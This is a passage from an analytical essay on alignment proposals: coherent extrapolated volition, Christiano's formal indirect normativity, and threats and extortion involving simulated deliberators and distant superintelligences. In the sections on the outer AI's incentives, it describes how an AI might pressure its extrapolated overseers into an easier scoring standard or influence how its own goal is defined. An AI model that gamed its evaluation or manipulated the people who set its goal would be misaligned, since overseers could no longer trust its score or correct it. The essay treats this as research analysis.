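One side of a forum debate thinks an AI with a logical decision theory could reach this position by itself, by adopting a policy of never doing what simulators want. They argue that simulators would target only an AI that gives in. The other side objects that an agent needs beliefs before it can tell what situation it is in. A malign hypothesis would seem to the AI like any other belief about the world, and the AI can't simply decide that its beliefs are meant to manipulate it. This objection is especially strong for an AI that is still learning whom to serve, because it has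 no settled goal by which to judge the policy. An atheist prior avoids the problem by removing the hypotheses before the AI begins to reason.

Kosoy thinks that such a prior might be very difficult to construct in practice. It would have to detect simulators inside any program that describes a universe, including kinds of simulators its designers had not imagined. It would also have to let the AI think about harmless simulations, such as the simulations of idealized people that its own extrapolation process runs. The designers might have to study the likely simulators in detail to know what to exclude. Kosoy warns that this knowledge could be dangerous, and says that people who acquire it would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from simulators.

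## How outside agents could influence the simulated deliberation

Even if an AI identifies the right people to serve, a distant superintelligence might influence what those people decide. The extrapolated people think for a very long time before reaching a conclusion, and they may think about other agents. If they decide to give in to one of these agents, the AI will carry out that decision as faithfully as any other.

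### Christiano's definition of a goal

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a method of finding its goal instead of stating it directly. CEV describes such a method in ordinary language, and *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes one mathematically. Christiano did not think his proposal was an adequate solution to controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

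The definition starts with a model of one person's brain. According to *Superintelligence 21*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, this model is the simplest system that would match detailed data about a real person. The simulated person has a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and can use it to copy themselves or run any other program. After as much thought as they want, they produce a number *U* between 0 and 1. A separate "outer" AI acts in the real world and tries to make *U* as high as possible.

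Nobody needs to run the simulation, because *U* has a definite value even if no one calculates it, just as the trillionth digit of pi does, and the AI can make informed guesses about that value. If the AI can reason as well as we can, it should realize that torturing people would probably lower *U*. A critic questions this in the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal for Less Wrong. If the definition contained only a scrambled code, from which an enormous search would recover the brain data, it would still specify the same person and the same *U*. We would still expect torture to lower *U*, but the AI could not work this out from the definition alone. The proposal's answer is that the AI could use people's understanding of one another or ask them. The critic wonders what it would ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally.

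Another commenter compares the simulated person to a kidnapping victim shut in a box for life to answer an obvious moral question. After ten years, the prisoner might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano expects the simulated person to begin by creating a pleasant workplace and a community, perhaps by reconstructing people from simulations of worlds like Earth. Others doubt that one person could organize a society while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Although these would be faults in the process itself, an isolated and unstable person may also be easier for outside agents to threaten.

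### Why the outer AI might want an easier goal

Christiano says that the simulated person would probably give the AI only a number, *U*, with no description of what it measures. Although mathematics already determines *U*, an AI could influence it, because the extrapolated people can use their computer to simulate Earth, including the AI, and choose *U* after seeing what the AI does there. An AI with a logical decision theory would treat its own choice as determining what they see. If it reasoned causally instead, it would think its actions couldn't affect *U* and would have no reason to prefer one to another.

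One commenter therefore describes the proposal as an acausal trade. The extrapolated people care about our world but can't act in it. The AI can, but it cares only about *U*, so they reward it with a high number for turning our world into a utopia.

An AI that can influence *U* by behaving well might also influence it in ways nobody wants. Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov debated this objection, which has four premises:

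1. The outer AI wants *U* to be high, so it would like the extrapolated people to choose an easy standard.
2. Its decision theory takes account of how its policy affects anyone who models it.
3. The extrapolated people are able to model it.
4. What they learn about it affects the standard they choose.

If all four are true, the AI has a reason to adopt a policy that would lead the extrapolated people to choose an easier standard. This would be a problem whether they produced a number, a formula or a description in words.

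Suppose the AI could score 0.9 under a demanding standard by giving humanity a very good future. It could instead adopt a policy of doing nothing useful unless the extrapolated people give it an automatic score of 1, and providing a mediocre future if they do. If they give in with probability *p*, this policy scores *p* on average, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.9. If the AI could score only 0.3 under the demanding standard, *p* would only need to be above 0.3.

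The extrapolated people have a good answer to this threat. They can award a score close to 1 for the best future the AI can achieve, which leaves it almost nothing to gain by holding out. They can also watch it reason about them, as Christiano suggests, and give a score of 0 to an AI that tries to manipulate them. They lose nothing by giving high scores, which puts them in an unusually strong bargaining position. But they must understand the AI well enough to know what it could have achieved and whether it is manipulating them.

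### Keeping the AI out

Nesov replied that the AI cannot control a program that doesn't listen to it. He called this a reverse version of the "AI box" problem, in which people try to confine a dangerous AI that may persuade them to release it. Here the people are inside the box and must keep the AI out. He concluded that the program should take no input and produce its result "blindly", without looking at how the outer AI would respond. In his view the objection added no new problem, because the people inside should already avoid running any dangerous AI, including the outer one.

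According to this reply, the AI's behavior doesn't have to affect the standard the people choose. But the people have to consider the AI's behavior at some point, because *U* is supposed to measure how well the AI does. Wei Dai asked what difference it made whether the simulated people gave the AI a formula to maximize or evaluated the formula themselves and reported the result. Either way, the formula would have to refer to the AI.

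Nesov distinguished controlling the score from controlling the people who define it. A student should be able to raise her mark by answering well, but not by influencing the examiner who writes the marking scheme. Similarly, the AI should affect *U* only after the extrapolated people have decided how to calculate it.

Wei Dai thought the simulated people might not keep to this separation. If they became powerful enough, they might decide they no longer needed it as a safety precaution. They might simulate part of the AI, or work out how it would respond to each definition they were considering, once they understood how to do so safely. They would have good reason to, because a definition that looks excellent might lead the AI to do something terrible. Christiano even hoped they would use *U* to control the AI in detail, for instance by encouraging it to replace itself with a different kind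 of agent.

The separation is easier to keep in the version of QACI that Leake and Persson formalize, because the simulated person can write the formula that scores the AI's actions without first observing the AI. But the formula can send further questions to other simulated versions of the person, so a short period of work could grow into a long deliberation, and a rule against modelling the AI would have to hold throughout.

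Nesov's rule is sound for the early stages, when the extrapolated people know too little to study the AI safely. But no one has shown that they would recognize when they could safely stop following it.

### Threats against the extrapolated people

The same objection applies to distant superintelligences. Suppose the extrapolated people search simulated universes for worlds like Earth, hoping to reconstruct some companions. They discover that many civilizations build superintelligences, including one whose goal is to make paperclips. Its policy is to look for extrapolation processes in other universes and make vast numbers of people suffer if a process allots nothing to paperclips. The extrapolated people believe the threat and give in, defining *U* so that the outer AI gets a high score only if it turns a tenth of its galaxies into paperclips.

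The outer AI might never think about this superintelligence. It could have a perfect policy for refusing threats and still make the paperclips, because making them is now part of its goal. Protecting the AI's own decisions from extortion is therefore not enough if the people who determine its goal remain vulnerable to it.

The extrapolated people could satisfy the outer AI with a high value of *U*, but they also lose this advantage with a superintelligence that wants paperclips, because it doesn't care about *U*. Giving it the real resources it wants means taking them from something people value.

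An outside superintelligence might also have unusual influence over the simulated people. Christiano points out that they would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another participant worries that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people would make the AI serve them instead of the biological humans outside. A superintelligence that could simulate them in its own region could then offer them long, happy lives there or threaten them with terrible ones. Altering the simulation would not change *U* directly, because the superintelligence would no longer be computing the process that defines *U*. But the people could not tell beforehand which version they were in, and fear of being in the altered one might affect what they did in both.

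Making such a threat credible would be difficult. As with threats against the AI, punishing the extrapolated people is pointless unless the threatener's policy affects what they decide. Since the process takes no input, it gives the same answer wherever it is computed, and an agent that could compute it would know whether the people gave in. But a process with unlimited computing power may require far more computation than any physical agent could perform, so a distant superintelligence would probably have to rely on an approximation. It would also need to know a lot about the particular person in the definition, unless it threatened all such processes in the hope that some would give in.

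A longer deliberation could make the people either more or less vulnerable, depending largely on whether thinking about threats makes them better at resisting. If they had a 0.1% chance of giving in during each century, and could never reverse the decision, they would have a 63% chance of giving in within 100,000 years. If that chance halved every century because they were learning how to deal with threats, their total risk would be only about 0.2%, however long they continued. Unlimited time could therefore benefit someone who worked out a sound policy early, but would put someone who kept returning to the same fear in great danger.

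The builders could learn little about this from short experiments. Wei Dai raises a related objection to Christiano's scheme in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. He thinks the AI would need superhuman abilities before it could work out the simulated people's answers to philosophical questions, so the builders could not safely test the complete system. The AI might also cause a disaster before it had those answers. A commenter replies that researchers could test the people and the AI separately. They could study how simulated people behave, once they can simulate human brains, and check whether an AI correctly evaluates simpler programs that everyone understands. These tests could find many ordinary faults, but people who refused threats for ten simulated years might still give in after a million, when they could model a threatener in far more detail.

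### An argument that its author withheld

A later post on Less Wrong announced a new argument, called X, against Christiano's approach. The author had discussed it with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious. X was based on "basilisks", ideas like Roko's that supposedly endanger people who think about them, and the forum banned discussion of them. The author therefore did not explain X, but wrote that readers who understood both basilisks and Christiano's approach should be able to work it out in about five minutes, since there was only one obvious way to combine them.

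The post does not specify who would make the threat, whom it would target, what it would demand or why anyone should believe it. The most likely reading is that the extrapolated people would think of an agent that threatens them and change the AI's goal to satisfy it. This is a reconstruction, and commenters interpreted X differently. Christiano's agreement is some evidence that the problem deserves attention, but it doesn't replace an argument that other people can examine.

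Yudkowsky responded to the general danger of blackmail, writing that a remote attacker could use it to take control of an AI whose designers had not prepared for it. This could happen to any AI that ended up with a logical decision theory, however its makers had defined its goal, and also to a causal reasoner that met agents able to make credible commitments. If this is what X was about, X gives no special reason to reject indirect normativity. Writing the goal by hand would remove the simulated people, but outside agents could still threaten the AI.

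Another reader asked whether people would want a friendly AI to blackmail Alice for a dollar if this would spare Bob some suffering. A third reader saw a general version of the problem but thought it too speculative to be the proposal's greatest weakness.

The most substantial defence in the comments is that the extrapolated people could notice any problem we can notice now. They could refuse to bargain while they were still thinking at a human level or using tools they did not understand. Only a problem they could not solve would then be fatal. This reasonably answers the charge that they would stumble into a threat, but it assumes they would recognize the danger before studying the threatener closely enough to give it a reason to act. The same commenter was more worried about the outer AI, which might lose a bargaining game of its own and stop trying to work out what the people wanted.

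### The contributors' check

Yudkowsky has proposed changing what the extrapolated people think about, but for a different purpose. Arbital describes a possible case in which 90% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want a world where they could own and mistreat artificial people. The people who helped build the AI might be horrified. They could take control, but CEV is supposed to remove that temptation. Yudkowsky suggests giving their extrapolated wishes a limited veto instead.

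The AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. It then extrapolates the contributors' wishes, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets them approve or reject the first result as a whole. If they reject it, the AI repeats the first extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors also reject this second result, the AI shuts down safely or its makers follow another plan they have agreed on.

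Extrapolated people who knew about the veto might try to get around it. Suppose the selfish majority rates its favorite world at 10, a milder version at 6 and the fallback at 0. If its members expect the contributors to reject the favorite but accept the milder version, they will ask for the milder version, and the contributors will have changed the outcome without using the veto.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to extrapolate everyone as though there were no check. If an extrapolated person worries about the check, the AI deletes that worry and works out what they would have thought without it.

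The contributors could also act strategically. If they rated everyone's result at 7 and the fallback at 8, they might reject a good future to get one they liked slightly more. Yudkowsky would therefore remove any thought of the fallback, or of rebuilding the AI, from their deliberation about the first vote. They would judge whether the result was too horrible to allow, without comparing it to what they might get by rejecting it.

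The veto gives limited protection against distant agents. If a threat led the extrapolated people to turn the whole universe into paperclips, the contributors would presumably reject that. But they might accept a result that gave up a tenth of the galaxies, since the rest could still be wonderful. The contributors' extrapolated selves might also have thought about the same superintelligence and reached the same conclusion about giving in to it.

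A living person could inspect the result instead. Arbital suggests a volunteer who answers only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room rigged to explode if the answer is "stop", so that the programmers learn nothing else. The main aim is to keep the programmers from rewriting a result they dislike. The volunteer would not have spent ages thinking about distant agents, which is an advantage over the extrapolated contributors. But Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly manipulate the mind of anyone who looks at it.

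### Deleting the fear of threats

If the AI can delete people's concern about a check, it might also be able to delete their concern about distant threats. The extrapolated people would then reach their conclusions as though those threats didn't exist, so a superintelligence that understood this would have no reason to punish them.

The check is much easier to remove, because the builders create it and know exactly what it is and when it happens. People's values also have little to do with whether someone will later vote on them, so a version of Fred who doesn't know about the vote should still be a good guide to what Fred wants.

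Threats would be hard to remove from the simulated deliberation because they have no clear boundary. The AI would need to recognize them among ordinary thoughts about other civilizations, suffering and the consequences of a decision, even if the extrapolated people had never called them threats. Since a threat and an offer can look the same, the AI might remove a good bargain along with the extortion. It would also have to trace how each deleted thought had affected later ones. If fear of a distant superintelligence had led people to develop a new moral theory, removing the fear but keeping the theory would leave the superintelligence's influence in place.

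The AI could carry out the deletion in several ways. It could stop people from thinking about distant superintelligences, which would be thorough but would remove a great deal of harmless knowledge. It could make them believe that no such agents existed, but they might discover contradictions in this belief and reason badly as a result. Or it could let them keep everything they knew but prevent threats from affecting their decisions, though they would then lack a motive they might have considered important.

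All of these conflict with the first requirement of CEV, that people should know everything the AI knows. They should also be able to consider all the arguments. Suppose a distant superintelligence would make a billion people suffer if the people deliberating refused its demand. If they were fully informed, they might prefer to comply, and an AI that deleted the threat from their minds would then act against their extrapolated wishes. But if the superintelligence made the threat only because it expected them to respond, they might be glad that the AI had made them unable to respond. So how much harm the deletion does depends on whether threateners would notice it and give up.

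Deletion would also rule out useful trades if it removed all thought of bargaining with distant agents. In the earlier square-root example, keeping all 100 units was worth 10, and the 20-unit deal was worth 10.7 if the partner had a 40% chance of reciprocating. Suppose the extrapolated people would make this deal if they could think about distant agents, but might instead give in to a threat that took 50 of their units and left them with a value of 7.1. Deletion would then be worthwhile only if they had more than about a 20% chance of giving in. If the threat took everything, the threshold would be about 7%. These figures leave out any suffering the threatener causes when people refuse, which could make the stakes far higher.

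One could reply that the deletion can't violate an exact standard of accuracy because none exists. *On the limits of idealized values* lists indeterminacy as one problem with the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. If several versions of Fred are equally good idealizations, his makers may have to choose one anyway, and they could choose one that ignores threats. But they would still need to justify the choice in a way Fred could accept. If they are allowed to remove one dangerous thought, they could easily end up being allowed to remove any thought that leads to an unwelcome answer, and CEV exists partly to keep programmers from doing that.

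A less drastic option is for the extrapolated people to agree not to model or bargain with distant agents until they have worked out how to respond to threats. With unlimited time, they would lose little by waiting, and they could still use what they learned later. They might also isolate a small group to study the subject while others watched for signs that its members' values were changing. For this to work, they would have to understand the danger in general terms before anyone examined a particular threatener, and the watchers would have to learn enough from the group to judge it without being influenced in the same way.

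## Threats among the people whose values are combined

The extrapolated people could put pressure on one another even if no outside agent reached them. The AI needs a rule for combining the different wishes of billions of people into one plan, and some rules give the most power to whoever is willing to do the most harm.

### Why the rule needs a fallback

Arbital suggests settling disagreements with a "parliamentary model", which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She gives 40% credence to a theory on which only human welfare matters, so 40% of the delegates in an imaginary parliament represent that theory and argue for the pork pie. Other delegates speak for pigs or clams, and all of them bargain before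 they vote.

A plain vote would let the largest bloc ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore give each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In Bostrom's earlier version, which *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reposts, the delegates only act as if the winner were chosen this way. Both versions give a large bloc a reason to make concessions to a small one.

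In Arbital's version, the delegates represent people instead of theories. The model should help a minority that feels strongly about something. Vegans, for instance, could use most of their influence to protect animals, and would probably succeed because few people would care much about being allowed to hurt animals.

The result of any bargaining depends heavily on the disagreement point, which is what happens without a deal. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives two reasons: nobody accepts a deal that is worse for them than no deal, and a party with little to gain from agreement can hold out for more. When a union and a company negotiate, the facts determine what happens if talks fail. No such facts exist for moral theories in someone's head or for extrapolated people inside a computation, so the designers must choose a disagreement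 point for them. Delegates who believe that chance will decide are using the "random dictator" baseline, in which a randomly chosen person gets whatever they want.

### Cederborg's objection

Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) argues that this baseline rewards people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky agreed, and added a note to Arbital with an example. Suppose that 1% of people would like to create a hell for everyone else. Assume that the other 99% agree on a heaven worth 1 to each of them, that an empty future is worth 0, and that hell is worth −100. Without a deal, each of the 99% expects

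0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

A future worth nothing is slightly better than this, so the 99% would let the 1% use every resource as they liked, as long as they created no hell. Yudkowsky concludes that the 1% "can steal the entire future".

The 1% have this power because hell is worse than heaven is good. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the 99% would have an expected value of 0.98 and would give up at most 2% of the future. In general, if a share *s* of people want a hell that is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, the others would give up as much as *s*(1 + *h*) of the future.

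| Share of people who want hell | Hell as bad as heaven is good | 10 times as bad | 100 times as bad | 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10% | All |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | All | All |

The problem also arises in small groups. A reviewer of Cederborg's post imagines five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The other four all want cake. If a spanking is only four times as bad for them as cake is good, picking one of the five at random to decide has an expected value of zero for them.

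In Cederborg's own, more extreme example, a few fanatics believe that heretics deserve to suffer, and would trade a small chance of inflicting the maximum punishment for a large chance of inflicting a lesser one. Suppose that the fanatics are 1% of the population and the maximum punishment is worth −10,000 to a heretic. Each heretic expects about −99 without a deal, so the heretics would vote for a guaranteed punishment almost as bad as Yudkowsky's hell. Cederborg sees no useful limit to how bad the punishment could be, because a superintelligence could always think of a worse maximum.

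These calculations give the most that the majority would concede, and the minority might get much less. Suppose the 1% would enjoy spending all the resources on harmless projects of their own almost as much as creating hell. The Nash bargaining solution, with every person counted equally, then gives them about 2% of the resources. They would get everything only if hell were about 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the 1% capturing the whole gain from a deal. The parliament has no rule against this, but they might not succeed. Under either method, though, people gain power by wanting to do more harm.

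The objection also holds only if some people still want hell after extrapolation. CEV is supposed to remove wishes based on ignorance or on hatred that people disown, and many fanatics might change their minds. But Cederborg points out that many people believe heretics deserve eternal torture. If one in a thousand people worldwide kept that belief, that would be about eight million people.

### Why refusing threats would not help

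The 1% in Yudkowsky's example would create hell even if they knew that nobody would ever offer them anything to stop. Under the reputation test, they are therefore not making a threat, and offering them something to stop is a trade. A policy of refusing to be extorted discourages people who plan harm only to get concessions, but not people who want the harm for its own sake. If the 99% refused to deal, they would be left with the −0.01 they started with.

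The 1% chance of hell exists only because the designers put it into the rules. They can remove it, but every way of doing so has a drawback.

### Choosing another baseline

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several other possible disagreement points. The table shows the Nash bargaining solution for the same example under four disagreement points, again on the assumption that the 1% value hell at 1 and their harmless projects at almost 1.

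| What happens without a deal | Value to each of the 99% | Value to each of the 1% | Resources the 1% get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person decides everything | −0.01 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Everyone gets the outcome they like least | −100 | 0 | 100% |
| Nobody uses the resources | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| The majority decides | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Starting the bargaining from each person's least favorite outcome is disastrous, because the 99% would give up almost anything to avoid hell. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider ignoring outcomes that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. This would exclude a hell that the 1% wanted only as a bargaining tactic, since a harmless project would please them just as much, but not a hell that they wanted more than anything else.

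Starting from unused resources gives the 1% exactly their share. But in practice, an AI that did nothing would leave today's world in place, with its existing distribution of power. One commenter on Arbital imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to be fair. People could reasonably object whether the dictator divided all resources equally or left everything as it was. Equal division wouldn't solve the problem anyway, because if the 1% could do whatever they liked with their share, they would use it to build a hell, and the others would again expect −0.01.

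Majority rule would stop a tiny group of fanatics but leave minorities unprotected. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) describes a case in which 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under majority rule, the AI does so. A real majority with such a weak preference would drop the idea if it risked a civil war, but a superintelligence could remove that risk. The parliament's element of chance was meant to prevent this kind of oppression.

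Another proposal keeps the random dictator but lets delegates vote only for plans that make nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that, among billions of people, anything the AI does will make someone worse off, and so will doing nothing. Whether doing nothing fails the test depends on what the plans are compared with. If they are compared with an inactive AI, doing nothing passes, but almost no other plan does.

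The designers could also avoid bargaining by adding up everyone's preferences, after rescaling them so that each person's ratings vary equally across the possible plans. Cederborg shows that this favors people with very narrow wishes. Suppose the AI is choosing among 10²² plans, and Bob wants exactly one of them and dislikes all the others equally. After rescaling, his favorite is 100 billion points ahead of every other plan. An ordinary person who likes half the plans and dislikes the other half rates their best plan only 2 points above their worst. Eight billion such people could outweigh a preference of at most 16 billion points, so Bob's plan would win even if it was the worst possible one for all of them.

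### Leaving out destructive wishes

If the project's contributors veto the first result, Yudkowsky's fallback CEV leaves out the parts of people's decision-making that would lead them to use unchecked power without caring about others. Someone who is cruel in one respect and kind in others would therefore keep some influence.

Arbital defends this as poetic justice. If it is acceptable to use power without regard for others, those who would do so can't complain when the contributors exclude them. The test would exclude most people who want to create hell. It might miss a fanatic who believes that suffering will save heretics' souls, since the fanatic does care about their welfare in a way. It could also exclude many ordinary people, because few have had the chance to show what they would do with unlimited power.

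Cederborg would instead give each person a say over wishes that concern them. The AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish reflected concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. In Yudkowsky's example, a dictator from the 1% could no longer choose hell. The other 99% would have an expected value of 0.99 without a deal, so they would concede at most 1% of the future.

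The drawback is that the AI no longer simply does what humanity as a whole wants. In Cederborg's illustration, Dave likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants the AI to change him so that he doesn't. They disagree about nothing else, and nobody has a view about personal freedom. An AI that carries out the group's will changes Dave, while one that gives him a say leaves him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both follow a group's wishes and reliably protect the group's members. A group that valued personal freedom might choose the same protection for its members, which makes the conflict less stark than in Dave's case, but the protection would last only as long as the group wanted it.

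This protection covers only the people whose wishes the AI combines, and the 1% might want to create new people and torture them. If the other 99% cared about those victims as much as about themselves, hell would again be worth −100 to them, even though none of them would be in it. Cederborg thinks giving people a say over wishes about themselves is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Extending that say to everyone the AI might create would protect these victims too, but the designers would have to decide which minds count.

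### Bargaining rules built to resist threats

Some bargaining rules reward threats directly. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* discusses the CoCo value, a rule for splitting the gains from cooperation. This rule bases the split on an imaginary contest in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus its opponent's, so being able to hurt the other side is an advantage.

Alex Appel's ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", is meant to avoid this. It puts the parties in a random order. Those who go first assume the others will look after their own interests, and offer them just enough to cooperate. Those who go later claim what is left of the gains. Each party's result is the average over all possible orders.

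Suppose Bob can choose between an option that gives him $40 and Alice $20, and another that gives him $30 and her $50. The only thing Alice can do is pay Bob. Both rules recommend that Bob choose the second option, which has the larger total, and that Alice then pay him.

| Bob's situation | CoCo value: Bob, Alice | ROSE value: Bob, Alice |
|---|---|---|
| He has only the two options | $50, $30 | $40, $40 |
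| He can also destroy $100 of Alice's money at no cost | $100, −$20 | $40, $40 |

Appel proves that the ROSE value stays the same when the parties gain any amount of power to destroy one another's payoffs, provided that they can use it alongside any other action. The ROSE value also maximizes the total payoff and gives every party at least what it could have secured alone. These results hold for any number of parties, but they assume that everyone can pay everyone else in a common currency. Without a common currency, there may be several solutions, and Appel has not proved that one always exists.

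The rule is less effective against a threat that spoils only some of the victim's options. For example, Bob might make all of Alice's options go badly except the one he wants. Under ROSE, he would still benefit from such a threat, but roughly in proportion to what he would gain by carrying it out, whereas under CoCo he would benefit in proportion to the harm. If Bob invented an action that would gain him $10 and cost Alice $100, under ROSE she would pay him about $10 not to take it.

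Resistance to threats gives little protection against people who sincerely want to harm others. If Bob would enjoy destroying Alice's $100 as much as receiving $60, his favorite option is worth $100 to him. The ROSE value then gives him $100 and leaves Alice $20 in debt, just as the CoCo value did when he was only bluffing. Yudkowsky's 1% resemble this Bob, who really wants to do the harm.

The protection ROSE would give the 99% depends on whether they can walk away. When two parties bargain, every ROSE solution is at least as good for both as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome, but neither may ask for an outcome that leaves the other worse off than having no deal. The 1% could not ask for hell if the 99% could always fall back on an empty future. Without that option, the hell that the 1% would choose as random dictator would still count in the coin toss. The designers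 therefore have to choose a safe no-deal baseline even if they adopt a threat-resistant rule.

### Bargaining with distant agents

An AI that trades with distant agents needs a disagreement point too. Treutlein thinks the natural choice is for each agent to pursue its own goals in its own region. John Nash proposed an alternative, in which each agent chooses the fallback that most improves its bargaining position. In one of Treutlein's examples, two agents get 3 points each if they ignore each other, but one of them can lower its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If that is the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution gives the threatener 4.75 points and its victim 2.5, which is less than the victim would get if the two ignored each other. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should refuse such coercion, and that it should matter even less between agents that never meet, but he considers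 the choice of disagreement point an open question.

Letting each agent pursue its own goals causes problems even without threats. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 5, 5 and 15 points on their own. The first two can get 8 each by working together, which leaves the third with 5. No deal can give the third agent the 15 it expects and also satisfy the other two, so the pair would do better to work together without it. He suggests a baseline that allows for such partnerships but excludes threats.

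Cederborg's objection seems to apply to these deals too, although this is an inference from the two arguments. Suppose that 1% of distant regions belong to agents that want suffering for its own sake, and that the other 99% are as good as heaven by human standards. With the same numbers as before, the average region is worth −0.01 to an AI that serves human values. The AI would have a strong reason to offer the destructive agents something in exchange for stopping, even if it refused all extortion. Its builders could give the extrapolated people a veto over what happens to them, but they could not impose that rule on another universe. How much the AI would offer depends on whether it believes such agents are common, and on whether their decisions depend on its own.

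An outsider might also gain by backing a destructive minority among the extrapolated people, though this too is inference. Suppose a distant paperclip maximizer would do something in its own region that the destructive 1% want if they used their share of our region's resources to make paperclips. In the Nash calculation with the random-dictator baseline, the 1% have 2% of the resources to offer, while an equally large group with harmless wishes would have only 1%. If the outsider could choose its allies, it would do best with the group that gets a disproportionately large share under the bargaining rule.

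Such an alliance faces the usual obstacles to acausal trade. The 1% would have to know about the outsider and care what happens in its region, and the outsider's behavior would have to depend on theirs. The outsider might also find a better partner in the 99%, who would control most of the resources under a fair rule. A baseline that gives destructive people no extra power would therefore protect the extrapolated people from one another and make the destructive ones less useful to outsiders.

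## Policies of refusing to be extorted

The designers of an AI can choose a bargaining rule for the people whose values it combines, but they can't impose one on a distant superintelligence. They can only influence how the AI would respond to that agent's threats. Some decision theorists argue that this is enough to prevent threats, because an AI with a logical or updateless decision theory would refuse to give in, and any agent able to predict this would have nothing to gain by threatening it.

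Yudkowsky has stated the conclusion without qualification. *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as writing that, according to the decision theories he helped to develop, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats". *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes him comparing an agent to a rock. Behaving like a rock is easy, he argues, so a rational agent should do at least as well as one, unless an opponent will accept a loss just to punish how the agent makes decisions. He thinks an agent gains from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers, but that "it doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity to respond to threats".

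### The blackmail program

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She can predict perfectly whether the target will pay, and because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts payment.

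Causal and evidential agents that receive the blackmail letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails them both, although either would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse. The functional agent considers what would follow from each output of its decision procedure. If the procedure's output is to pay when a letter arrives, the blackmailer sends one and the agent loses $1,000. The functional agent refuses because, with that output, the blackmailer never starts the program and no letter comes.

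In a second case, the causal and evidential agents choose differently. A homeowner hears a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, asks her for $1,000 in a letter. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. An evidential agent pays, because paying after getting the letter would prove that her house is sound. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If one house in 100 has them, agents who pay lose $10,990 on average and agents who refuse lose $10,000.

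| Theory | Blackmail program | Termite letter | Threat from a distant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Pays | Refuses | Ignores it |
| Evidential | Pays | Pays | May pay |
| Functional | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses if that policy costs less on average |

The last column is an inference from how the theories work. A causal agent pays in the first case because its payment physically stops the program. It could not affect an agent in another universe, so it would keep its resources unless it thought that agent might be simulating it. An evidential AI might pay because paying would be evidence that the distant agent will behave in a way it prefers. A functional AI also has to consider the distant agent's predictions, so it needs its policy of refusing to protect it from a danger that a causal AI would mostly avoid anyway.

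### When refusing costs less

Real predictors make mistakes. Suppose that an agent with a policy of paying always receives the threat and loses the amount demanded, *d*. An agent with a policy of refusing still receives the threat and suffers the harm, *D*, with probability *r*. On average, the first agent loses *d* and the second loses *rD*, so refusing is better when

*r* < *d*/*D*

For the blackmail program, *d*/*D* is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so the functional agent refuses, even after receiving a letter the blackmailer sent by mistake. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

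The functional agent therefore gives in to blackmail when a policy of giving in loses less than a policy of refusing. This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's claim about rational agents in general.

In Baumann's example, Alice demands $1,000 and threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000, so the threshold is 10%. Earlier, when Bob considered only the threat he had received, he refused if there was less than a 10% chance that Alice would press the button. An updateless Bob can refuse even if he is certain she will press it, as long as fewer than 10% of refusers in his position ever receive the threat.

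Bob's better policy now depends on how accurately Alice predicts him. Suppose she threatens him only if she expects him to pay, and she is right with probability *a* whichever policy he has. A policy of paying costs him $1,000 × *a* on average, and a policy of refusing costs him $10,000 × (1 − *a*), so he does better by refusing if she is right more than about 91% of the time. A refuser therefore has more to fear from a less accurate threatener.

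The threshold rises if paying invites further demands, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* warns. With the nine extra demands imagined earlier, a policy of paying would cost Bob $10,000, so he should refuse at any *r* below 100%.

### Threats of extreme harm

A threatener can also lower the threshold by threatening more harm. The table keeps the demand at $1,000.

| Threatened harm | Refusing is better if *r* is below | Average loss from refusing if *r* is 0.1% |
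|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | $10 |
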